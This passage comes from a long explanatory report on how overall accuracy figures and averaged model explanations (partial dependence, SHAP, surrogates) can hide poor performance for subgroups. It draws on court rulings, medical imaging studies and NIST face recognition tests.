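The court also ruled that judges could consider a score but could not let it determine the sentence. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by the tool's maker, equivant, emphasises this point, noting that the sentencing judge had explained that other, independent factors supported the score. This is the best argument for the ruling. A judge who ignores COMPAS still has to estimate the risk, and nobody has tested that judge's intuition on minority offenders either.

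But the warnings are hard to act on. Suppose a judge sees a high score for a Black defendant and a note that the tool may overrate minority offenders. Without error rates for each group, the judge can only guess whether to reduce the estimate slightly, reduce it a lot or ignore it. A study of Wisconsin offenders could have provided those rates, but the court did not require one as a condition of using COMPAS.

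### The right to an explanation in the EU

An Austrian case concerned what a company must tell someone about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision, which people are entitled to under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

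According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company's explanation must enable the person assessed to understand the decision and challenge it. Giving only a formula is not enough. The company has to explain which of the person's data it used and how. It can do this by describing how different data would have changed the result, and it does not have to disclose the algorithm. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, if the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, a court or public authority must see it and weigh the competing interests.

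This is a right to a local explanation, and such an explanation shows little about how well a model works for a group. Suppose a credit model underrates people who have recently moved to Austria because their financial records are short. The company could truthfully tell a newcomer that her short record had lowered her score and that a longer one would have got her the contract. She could correct a wrong date in her file, but she would not learn whether newcomers with her score usually pay their bills, because finding that out requires the payment records of many people.

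The ruling did not address whether the agency had tested its model on any group, and the customer did not need to raise the issue to win. Her right also applies only after a company has made a decision about her, so it does little to help someone decide whether to approve the model.

### A proposed rule for evidence from AI

US federal judges already check that an expert witness's methods are reliable, but it is unclear whether those checks apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. For example, a witness might present a facial recognition match without knowing how the software works. The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the same checks to such output.

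The latest draft, which Furman (2026) sets out with an explanatory note in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, addresses the choice between explaining a model and testing it. An expert would normally have to explain how the system reliably produced the result. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. But an expert can overcome that problem by describing how the system was trained and presenting studies that show a low error rate. In exceptional cases, strong validation studies could even make an expert unnecessary.

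The note also tells judges to consider whether the training data are representative enough to produce accurate results "for the population involved in the case at hand", and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. If a match identified a Black woman, a judge following the note would have reason to ask how the software performs on Black women. But the note does not require the low error rate to hold for her group, and a party might offer only a general description of the training data, as the software's maker did in *Bridges*.

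The rule is not in force and may never be. The public could comment on the first version from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters wanted to wait until AI evidence caused more problems, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that it was already causing them, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the advisory committee revised the draft but did not send it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether a rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

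### Who has to find out?

| Case | Source of the duty or right | What the court required |
|---|---|---|
| *Ewert* | A law on federal prisons in Canada | Research on Indigenous prisoners, if the service keeps using the tools |
| *Bridges* | The equality duty on British public authorities | Reasonable steps to find out about race and sex bias |
| *Loomis* | The constitutional right to due process | Written warnings and limits on how judges use the score |
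| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | The GDPR | An explanation of the customer's own result |

Only *Ewert* and *Bridges* required an organisation to investigate how its model worked for a group, and in both cases a statute made that possible. The statute mattered because, with the same tools and the same experts, Ewert won on whether the service had checked the tools but lost where he had to prove harm. Bridges did not allege that the software discriminated, and a claim on that basis would have needed evidence that the force had never collected.

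These duties are narrow. The Canadian law applies to the federal prison service, so a Canadian bank with an untested credit model has no duty under it. The majority also relied on a provision that requires the service to respond to the needs of Indigenous people. The British duty covers public bodies and others that carry out public functions, so it would not normally apply to a shop that bought the same facial recognition software.

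Where no such duty exists, an organisation may have a reason to avoid testing, because a measured gap between groups is evidence that someone could use against it in a discrimination claim. If the organisation has not tested, the claimant has to produce that evidence, usually without access to the model or the data.

Court rulings also come late. Ewert first complained about the tools in April 2000, 18 years before he won. South Wales Police began scanning crowds more than three years before the Court of Appeal ruled. But the British duty applies as soon as an authority starts considering a policy, so a police force choosing a facial recognition system has to look into race and sex bias before deploying it.

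## How much can an overall performance figure conceal?

An approver who has no results by group usually still has one number, such as "95 percent accurate". That number is an average in which each group counts in proportion to its size:

overall accuracy = share of group × accuracy in group + share of the rest × accuracy in the rest

Suppose a model classifies 3 percent of cases with 60 percent accuracy and the other 97 percent with 96.1 percent accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 0.03 × 60 + 0.97 × 96.1, or about 95 percent. The error rate in the small group is about ten times the rate in the rest, yet raising the small group's accuracy to 96.1 percent would raise the overall figure by only 1.1 points. In a test on 1,000 cases, chance could change the overall figure by more than that.

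A model could get every case in the small group wrong and still score the same 95 percent, as long as it got 97.9 percent of the others right. A group's error rate cannot exceed the overall error rate divided by the group's share of cases. If the overall error is 5 percent, a group that makes up half the cases can have an error rate of at most 10 percent, but a group smaller than 5 percent of cases can have any error rate up to 100 percent.

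Dialysis patients make up 5 percent of the hospital's records, and the model makes wrong predictions for 36 percent of these patients. Leaving them out would reduce the overall error rate only from 12 percent to 10.7 percent.

### Subsets that nobody had labelled

The term hidden stratification comes from medical imaging, where one label often covers several visibly different conditions. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or at its edge. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tried three ways of measuring how much performance varies within such a label, and found differences of up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets.

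In schema completion, a specialist lists the important subtypes in advance and labels the test images accordingly. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The detection model had an AUC of 0.994. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random abnormal image than to a random normal one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The model found 98.1 percent of all the fractures but only 90 percent of the subtle ones. There were just 38 subtle fractures, so it missed about four.

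The team also used this approach on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal implants and 0.76 for worn joints. The team thought this gap was unlikely to matter to patients because worn joints are rarely an urgent finding.

Error auditing starts from the model's mistakes. A radiologist looked through the errors of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain:

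| Test images of collapsed lungs | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The drain was a spurious signal, and 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test had one. The overall figure of 0.87 therefore mostly measured how well the model recognised patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model was much worse at finding untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill, so a hospital that wanted it to catch new cases would have learned little from the overall figure.

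In the third approach, a computer groups similar images and looks for groups with many errors. Of two groups of collapsed-lung images, the worse-performing one had a drain visible in 17 percent of images, compared with 84 percent in the other, so a person inspecting both could have spotted the pattern. The method did not separate the images of worn joints.

More recent work suggests that some weak spots do not correspond to anything in a patient's file. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) trained models on X-rays from one collection and tested them on that collection and three others. They grouped the test images by their balance of fine detail and broad shading, which can depend on the equipment and on how software processes the image. In one of the new collections, the overall AUC for detecting fluid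 around the lungs was 0.835. It stayed between 0.82 and 0.87 for every group defined by age, sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, but was 0.645 in the weakest group defined by image detail.

This second result is less solid than the chest-drain example because the group was chosen for scoring worst and seems to be a pool of images too unusual to fit any larger cluster. Across nine combinations of condition and collection, such pools scored below average in seven and above average in two. Still, an evaluator who had checked age, sex and beam direction would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

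### Better on average and worse for most cases

Approvers also use overall figures to choose between models. Earlier research suggested this was fairly safe even when a model moved to a new setting, because models that are more accurate on data like their training data also tend to be more accurate on data from elsewhere. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found large sets of cases from elsewhere on which the models that were more accurate on data like their training data were less accurate.

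For chest X-rays, the team trained 1,800 models on images from four collections and measured each model's accuracy on other images from the same sources. They then ran the models on 71,433 images from a fifth source and recorded which images each model got right. Their algorithm, OODSelect, searches those new images as follows:

choose the subset of size S that minimises: correlation(accuracy in the old setting, accuracy on the subset)

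The correlation is computed across models, so it is close to 1 if the models that did best in the old setting also do best on the subset, and negative if they tend to do worse. There are far too many possible subsets to try them all, so the algorithm gives every image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps. The team then checks the chosen subset on models that were not used in the search.

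The correlation was 0.86 across all the new X-rays, so the usual rule seemed to hold. But it was −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total. In other kinds of data, the team recorded the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. It made up 6 percent of a set of sketches, 25 percent of a set of wildlife photographs and about half of a set of online comments.

In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the paper, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This is possible, but the paper's evidence supports a weaker claim. A correlation of −0.3 means that models that did better on average tended to do somewhat worse on the subset, with many exceptions, but it does not mean that the top model came last.

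It may seem impossible for a model to be better on average and worse for three quarters of patients, but a correlation reflects the direction of a difference and not its size. Suppose model B beat model A at the old hospital, and both then move to a new one:

| Patients at the new hospital | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent of patients | 80% correct | 78% correct |
| The other 25 percent | 60% correct | 90% correct |
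| Everyone | 75% correct | 81% correct |

Model B is slightly worse for most patients but much better for the rest, so it performs better on average. Many people would still choose it. The 75 percent figure for X-rays could therefore reflect small losses, and it is not the share of patients whom the best model misdiagnosed.

The algorithm looks for subsets with a negative correlation, so it might find them in any data. The team's checks mostly address this concern. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the subsets the algorithm found are not simply the hardest cases. The pattern also held, though less strongly, when the team searched with some families of models and tested with others.

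The affected patients are harder to identify. The paper describes them as patients with an enlarged area around the heart or conditions of the lining of the lungs. But one category of lining conditions made up 68 percent of the selected X-rays and 61 percent of all the X-rays, a difference too small to identify the subset. Most of the other datasets had no records of such conditions. The study is strong evidence that a model with a better average can perform worse on many cases, but an approver could not use it to name a group that needs protection.

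### Face recognition, group by group

*Gender Shades*, an influential 2018 paper, tested software that determines a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The software performed much worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests hundreds of face recognition systems, which judge whether two photographs show the same person. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the laboratory adjusts each system so that it wrongly matches 3 in every 100,000 pairs of different people overall, then calculates this error rate for each combination of age, sex and region of birth. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the top system as of March 2025 wrongly matched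 about 1 in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65.

Both rates are higher than the overall rate, which is about 1 in 33,000. The likely reason is that NIST's group tests compare people of the same age group, sex and region, while the overall rate also includes pairs who look nothing alike. An overall figure can therefore look better than the result for even the best group.

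Errors have roughly halved every two years, but the demographic gaps have not closed. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that they remained in September's results. For age estimation, though, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes smaller gaps in the newest systems.

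In *Bridges*, the judges had no way to calculate how often the software wrongly flagged people in each group. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) supplies such figures for a different product, which British police were already using to identify faces from crime scenes and other images. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. To measure false positives, it searched for volunteers who were not in the database, so any match was wrong. The results depend on the similarity threshold, which the user can set:

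| Group | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | People correctly found, threshold 0.8 | People correctly found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| White women | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |

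At a threshold of 0.8, the software found almost everyone in every group, but the rate of false matches varied far more between groups. An evaluator who looked only at correct identifications would have seen no problem. Even results by ethnicity would have been misleading, because the false match rate of 5.5 percent for Black people combines a very high rate for women with a low rate for men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches for everyone, but the software then missed 17 percent of Black men and 1 percent of Asian men.

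A false match could make someone in the database a suspect, although officers review the matches first. It does not directly affect the unknown person in the photograph.

The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that nobody had told the regulator about the bias until the week before, although it was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the software was out of date and that its maker says later versions are significantly less biased.

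The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says has "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That phrase can describe a system with equal error rates or a test too small to detect a difference. For the old software at a threshold of 0.85, the false match rate was 1.2 percent for Black women and zero for white people. The National Physical Laboratory considered the differences at that setting too small to be statistically significant.

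### The case for overall figures

Overall figures use every test case, so they are more stable than results for small groups. In the example of the model with 95 percent accuracy, a test on 1,000 cases would include only 30 from the small group. If the model got 60 percent of those right, its true accuracy for the group could be anywhere from about 42 to 75 percent. Comparing two small groups is harder still. The Federation of American Scientists warns that dividing one noisy error rate by another amplifies the noise, which affects ratios such as the one between West African women and Eastern European men. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that, in practice, error rates differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5, far less than in NIST's tests.

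An overall figure also gives an analyst little opportunity to pick a convenient result afterwards. Someone who compares 20 separate groups has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" gap at the 5 percent level, even if the model works equally well for all of them. Halimi and colleagues also divided their X-rays at random. The AUC varied more than half as much between the random groups as it did between the groups based on image detail, so much of the variation between the image-detail groups could be due to chance.

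If developers instead rank models by their accuracy on the worst group, those rankings can also change from one dataset to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared training methods designed to stop models relying on spurious signals. The method with the best worst-group accuracy on one set of images was second-worst on another.

These are good reasons to report an overall figure, but overall figures are harder to compare than they look because they depend on who is in the test. With the threshold at 0.7, the British police software produced a false match in 34 percent of searches when the test had equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that the rate would be 15 percent if the searches matched the ethnic mix of the census. A buyer might think the second figure came from a much better product,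 even though the software would be the same.

An evaluator can also name the groups before the test, as the FDA's draft guidance encourages manufacturers to do, to avoid choosing convenient ones afterwards. Results for small groups would still be noisy, but could be informative enough to act on. In the example with 30 cases, the highest plausible accuracy for the group is 75 percent, far below the 96.1 percent for everyone else.

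## How does a summary of a model lose sight of a subgroup?

Most global explanations are averages, so a small group can disappear from them as it can from an overall accuracy figure. Opposite effects can cancel out, a strong effect on a few people can nearly vanish in the average, and a simple imitation of the model can match its predictions well for most people but badly for one group.

### Cancellation

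Suppose a model gives each person a score between 0 and 1 based on two features: x, which runs from 0 to 1, and whether the person belongs to a minority that makes up 5 percent of the population.

score in the majority = 0.2 + 0.6x

score in the minority = 0.8 − 0.6x

Raising x from 0 to 1 raises a majority member's score from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers a minority member's score from 0.8 to 0.2. The partial dependence plot for x is the average of the two lines, weighted by group size:

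PD(x) = 0.95 × (0.2 + 0.6x) + 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.6x)

= (0.19 + 0.04) + (0.57 − 0.03)x

= 0.23 + 0.54x

The curve rises almost as steeply as the majority's line. A reader would expect a minority member with x = 1 to score 0.77, but the model gives that person 0.2. The plot doesn't reveal this exception, because a model that scored everyone at 0.23 + 0.54x would produce the same curve.

If the minority's share is p, the slope is 0.6 × (1 − 2p). When the two groups are the same size, the curve is flat at 0.5. A reader would conclude that x doesn't matter, even though moving it from 0 to 1 changes everyone's score by 0.6.

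Goldstein and colleagues found a milder case in real data on Boston house prices. Their model predicted the typical price in a neighbourhood, and the partial dependence plot for the average age of the homes was almost flat. But the predicted price tended to rise with age in neighbourhoods where homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall in the others. The differences reached about 14 percent of the range of prices.

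Ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value avoids part of this problem, because it ignores minus signs, so one person's value cannot cancel another's. But *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) points out that effects can also cancel within one person's SHAP value. That value combines the feature's average effect with a share of its interactions, which are the ways its effect depends on other features.

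Suppose that x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in both groups, so the average score is 0.5. For a minority member with x = 1, revealing x first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.77, a change of +0.27. Revealing group membership first leaves the expected score at 0.5, and revealing x then lowers it to 0.2, a change of −0.30. The SHAP value of x is the average of the two changes, −0.015, which is close to zero even though setting x to 0 would raise this person's score from 0.2 to 0.8. Nearly all of the attribution goes to group membership, at −0.285.

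### Dilution

Suppose that a feature has an absolute SHAP value of 0.40 for 2 percent of people and zero for everyone else. Its mean is:

0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.008

Another feature has an absolute SHAP value of 0.03 for everyone, so its mean is 0.03 and it ranks higher, even though its effect on any one person is less than a tenth of the first feature's effect on the people it affects. The first feature would rank higher only if it affected more than 7.5 percent of people. In a model with dozens of features, the first feature might not appear in a chart of the top ten.

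The same thing happens in the two-group model. Group membership has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.014, compared with 0.136 for x, even though it determines whether x raises or lowers the score.

Averaging feature importance over all cases is still normal practice. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a study of tiny particles that carry drugs to organs other than the liver, computes one mean absolute SHAP value per feature over all its test samples, then combines the rankings from three models. This is a sensible way to find features that matter in general, but it can easily miss one that is decisive for a few cases.

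*CIMLA* (2023) squares the SHAP values, averages them and takes the square root, to match the usual measure of importance in linear models. This also reduces dilution, because it gives large values more weight. The feature that matters to 2 percent of people would score 0.40 × √0.02, or about 0.057, and would now rank above the feature worth 0.03 for everyone. It would still rank below if it affected fewer than about 0.6 percent of people.

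Analysts can also look at the individual values before averaging them. Lundberg and colleagues found rare but strong risk factors this way in their study of mortality.

### Poor fit

A surrogate model has to be simple enough to read, so it cannot copy everything the original model does. Suppose an analyst imitates the two-group model with an additive surrogate, which gives each feature its own curve, so group membership cannot change the slope of x. The best fit by squared error is 0.23 + 0.54x for everyone, the same line as the partial dependence plot. If a score above 0.5 counts as a yes, the surrogate matches the model's decision for 95 percent of people, a share that includes everyone in the majority and no one in the minority.

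Overall fidelity, like overall accuracy, weights each part of the data by its size. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, shows how much this can matter even for a local surrogate, which imitates a model around a single case. In a simulation with 50 cases, the average squared disagreement between surrogate and model was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood of a case but 0.109 close to the case itself, where the explanation was supposed to apply. Only about 4 percent of the test points fell that close. Compared with a constant guess, the surrogates reduced disagreement by an average of 74 percent over the whole neighbourhood but only 26 percent near the case.

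Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested whether surrogates fit some demographic groups worse than others. They used four datasets and trained two models on each, a neural network and a logistic regression (a simple weighted sum converted into a probability). They then imitated each model with an additive surrogate and a small decision tree. On separate test data, they measured how far the surrogate's fidelity for the worst-fitted group fell below its fidelity for everyone. The results for the neural networks were:

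| Prediction | Groups | Gap with additive surrogate (points) | Gap with decision tree (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race, five groups | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race, two groups | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps, including those for the logistic regressions, ranged from 0 to 13.5 points. Every gap above 1.5 points came from the bar exam data, so the study is better evidence that large gaps can occur than that they are common. It also compared only broad groups, leaving out combinations such as Black women because each would have had too few people.

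Training the original models on equal numbers from each group did not eliminate the gaps. Training the decision-tree surrogates on equal numbers did not reliably help either, and in one case it made the gap substantially larger. The worst-fitted group was not always the smallest.

The two-group model suggests why balancing the groups may not be enough. If the analyst trains the additive surrogate on equal numbers from both groups, the best line is flat at 0.5. The gap in fidelity disappears, but only because the surrogate is now useless for both groups. It cannot represent two different slopes, however much data it is trained on.

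Poor fit can also make a model look fairer than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that:

surrogate's gap in approvals = model's gap in approvals + difference in the surrogate's average error between the groups

Suppose a model approves 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women, while its surrogate approves 66 percent of men and 60 percent of women. The gap is 20 points in the model but only 6 in the surrogate, so an approver who read only the surrogate would underestimate it. Errors in the opposite direction would make the gap look too large. A simple explanation may also reassure people too easily. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which students thought simplified decision trees were fairer than explanations of a complex model, even though the underlying decisions were equally biased.

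Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) later looked for the causes of fidelity gaps in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups and explained models' predictions with LIME, which fits a local surrogate around each case. Changing the smaller group's share of the training data from 5 to 50 percent made little difference, and the gap between the groups never exceeded 1.6 points. But when a feature had a very different relationship with the outcome in each group, the gap reached 27.6 points for a neural network. It stayed below 1 point for logistic regression, presumably because a simple surrogate can easily copy a simple model.

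The gaps were smaller in real data. When Mhasawade and colleagues trained models to predict income using data with equal numbers of men and women, the gap was between 4.6 and 7.8 points. The study tested local surrogates, so its numbers don't apply to global ones. Still, its main finding fits the two-group model, in which opposite slopes cause the problem.

Even a high-fidelity surrogate gives limited evidence about a model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained linear surrogates to imitate neural networks and found several that copied the network closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The small part of the network's behaviour that a surrogate misses may be what makes the network accurate.

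### Looking behind the average

Several methods try to recover what an average hides. They differ in what an analyst has to know about the group beforehand.

| Method | Result | What the analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Individual curves | One curve for each person | Nothing to draw the curves, but a recorded feature to tell whose curves are unusual |
| Regional effect plots | One curve for each part of the data | No group names, but the data must contain features that separate the group |
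| Clusters and cohorts | Sets of people with similar explanations | Roughly how many groups to look for |
| Importance by group | A separate ranking for each group | Who belongs to the group, or which characteristics might define it |

Goldstein and colleagues proposed drawing the individual curves that a partial dependence plot averages, which they call individual conditional expectation curves. For 1,000 people in the two-group model, the plot would have 950 rising lines and 50 falling ones, so the smaller group would be hard to miss.

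Real curves start at different heights and overlap, so the paper suggests some refinements. An analyst can shift all the curves to start at zero, which makes differences in shape easier to see. An analyst can also plot each curve's slope and how much the slopes vary between people. Colouring the curves by a second feature can show which group a pattern comes from, and the team used this to connect the Boston curves to the number of rooms.

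The method works less well on large datasets because the lines cover one another. Analysts often plot a random sample instead, but a sample of 100 people has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population.

### Letting an algorithm divide the data

*VINE* (Britton, 2019) automated the search for unusual curves. It clusters curves with similar slopes, then looks for a simple rule to describe each cluster, such as "weekends". The analyst must choose the number of clusters, and the rules may fit the clusters poorly. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) tested VINE on simulated data and found that it separated the curves sensibly with two clusters, but with five it left curves of different shapes in the same cluster.

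REPID reverses the order. It considers only groups that a simple rule can describe, and picks the rule that makes the curves within each group most alike. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a feature and compute every person's individual curve at a fixed set of values.
2. Subtract each curve's own average, so that only its shape counts.
3. Measure how much the curves in a set of people N differ from the average curve of that set:

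   risk(N) = Σₖ Σᵢ [ curveᵢ(xₖ) − average curve of N at xₖ ]²

Here i runs over the people in N and k over the chosen values of the feature. For every other feature and every possible cut-off, the method divides the people in two and adds up the risks of the two parts. It keeps the division with the lowest total, then repeats the process within each part until a stopping rule applies.

In the two-group model, the minority is 5 percent of the population but accounts for 95 percent of the risk, because its curves are far from the average. Dividing people by group membership reduces the risk to zero, so REPID would find the reversal at once.

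Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on 500 simulated cases in which one feature's effect depended strongly on a second feature and weakly on a third. The method split first on the second feature, which removed 83.5 percent of the variation between curves, and then on the third, which removed another 14 percent. It did not split on any of the features that had no influence on the effect.

For a model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, the ordinary partial dependence plot shows that the predicted chance of survival falls until about age 20 and then levels off. The REPID method divided the passengers mainly by sex, class and fare. Women who travelled in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare had a high predicted chance of survival at every age. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance dropped sharply between childhood and their twenties. The average curve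 therefore described some passengers quite well and others badly.

REPID can still miss a small group. In the *Titanic* analysis, each region had to contain at least 30 of the 891 passengers, so no group smaller than 3.4 percent could get its own curve. REPID can also separate large groups with a mild difference before a small group with an extreme one. For example, a reversed effect in 1 percent of people adds only about a third as much risk as a difference between two halves of the population with slopes of 0.4 and 0.8. REPID would separate the halves first and might stop before reaching the small group. It also cannot split on a feature missing from the data, such as whether a patient lives alone.

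*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that makes regional plots and measures how much an average curve hides. The measure, called heterogeneity, is the typical distance between individual effects and the average curve. According to *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), its square is the smallest average squared error that any single curve can achieve within a region, so a high value means that no single curve would fit the region well.

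The package's main example is a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals. One curve per feature reproduces 70.3 percent of the variation in the model's predictions, and allowing separate curves for parts of the data raises this to 90.2 percent. Most of the gain comes from the hour of the day, because the model predicts two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days.

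By default, the software rejects any split that adds less than 1 percentage point to the share of variation explained. This keeps the explanation short but also filters out small groups. Suppose the features in the two-group model account for a tenth of the variation in a larger model's predictions. The software would then reject a split for the minority if it made up less than about 2.6 percent of the population, even though the effect of x is completely reversed in that group.

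Few analysts have ready access to these tools. In July 2026, Gkolemis and colleagues checked the documentation of nine other software libraries and found only one, which was research code, that could identify regions automatically and draw curves for them.

Disagreement between ordinary explanations can also be a warning sign. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, give an example in which a feature's effect is +3x in half the population and −3x in the other half. One measure of the feature's influence is zero because it counts only the average effect, while another includes the whole interaction. The two measures agree within each half, and *GRANITE* uses this agreement to search for regions where different methods give similar answers. Correlated features can also cause disagreement, so disagreement is a reason to look further but does not prove that a subgroup is hidden.

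### Grouping people by their explanations

An analyst can group people whose local explanations look alike, instead of dividing them by their features. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) do this in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* by converting each person's feature attributions into percentages, clustering people with similar rankings, and reporting the size of each cluster. They tested the method on simulated data in which one feature mattered for about three quarters of cases and another for the rest. It found two clusters, containing 72 and 28 percent of the cases.

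The method ignores whether a feature raises or lowers the score, so two people look identical when a feature has equally strong but opposite effects on their scores. Keeping the signs solves this. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) clusters signed SHAP values and, in simulated data, separates cases where one feature raises the prediction and another lowers it from cases where those effects are reversed.

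Even when their signs are kept, SHAP values can mislead because they compare each person with the whole population. Meng and colleagues therefore argue that averaging ordinary local explanations within a group is not enough. Two models could treat everyone in a group identically and still get different explanations for that group because they treat people outside it differently.

Their method, CohEx, first divides people into cohorts at random. It recomputes each person's explanation using only the other members of that person's cohort, forms new cohorts from the results, and repeats both steps until the grouping stops improving. It then starts again from other random divisions and keeps the best result. In the two-group model, the minority member with x = 1 had a SHAP value of −0.015 for x. If the comparison includes only the minority, the value becomes −0.30, which reflects how strongly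 x lowers scores in that group.

An analyst using CohEx has to specify roughly how many cohorts to expect. A small group is likely to end up inside a larger one if that number is too low, but setting it too high makes the explanation almost as long as a list of individual cases.

Another method from 2025 has the same trade-off. In *Group Explainability Through Local Approximation*, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues cluster the training data and fit a separate logistic regression to each cluster. These regressions serve as both the model and its explanation. Starting with 3 clusters per class produced between 3 and 4 regressions on average, with an AUC of 0.78. Starting with 50 per class raised the AUC to 0.89 but produced about 58 regressions, which few approvers would read. The method also doesn't describe who is in each cluster, so an approver would still have to work out whether one consisted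 mostly of, say, dialysis patients.

People can help interpret clusters. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a visual tool for exploring them and reports that the tool encouraged users to come up with more ideas about a model. Ideas about a group are useful, but someone still has to check them.

### A different effect may be the right one

If an analyst already has a group in mind, the simplest approach is to explain the model separately for that group. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) fits a separate decision-tree surrogate for each of two groups to explain a model that predicts long-term unemployment. Older age appears as an additional risk factor in the tree for German job seekers. The paper suggests that the model may have learned different patterns for the two groups. That could make its predictions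 more accurate, but scoring people on different grounds may be unfair.

Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for such differences automatically. For a feature j and a group G, they measure:

disparity = | average importance of j in G − average importance of j overall |

The algorithm looks for the largest disparity among groups defined by combinations of protected characteristics, such as race and sex. The data must therefore record those characteristics, but nobody has to guess in advance which combination to check.

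Chang and colleagues trained a model to predict reoffending from the public COMPAS data. The number of previous offences was much more important for a group that made up about 9 percent of the training data and consisted largely of Native American and African American men. Yet the model's accuracy was only about 1 point lower for this group, and its false positive rate about 1 point higher. They note that a difference in importance does not guarantee unfair treatment, although the two often occurred together in their experiments.

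The finding was still useful, because when the team trained a separate model for the group, accuracy rose by 7 percent and the false positive rate fell by 7.5 percent. A group can therefore have nearly average error rates and still be poorly served if a better model for it is possible.

As with error rates, a search through many groups will turn up some large differences by chance. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) calls this selection bias. An analyst can reduce it by measuring the differences again on data not used in the search, as Chang and colleagues did.

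None of these differences proves that the model is wrong. In the two-group model, x might really have opposite effects on the two groups. The reversed slope would then be correct, and a model that used 0.23 + 0.54x for everyone would fail the minority.

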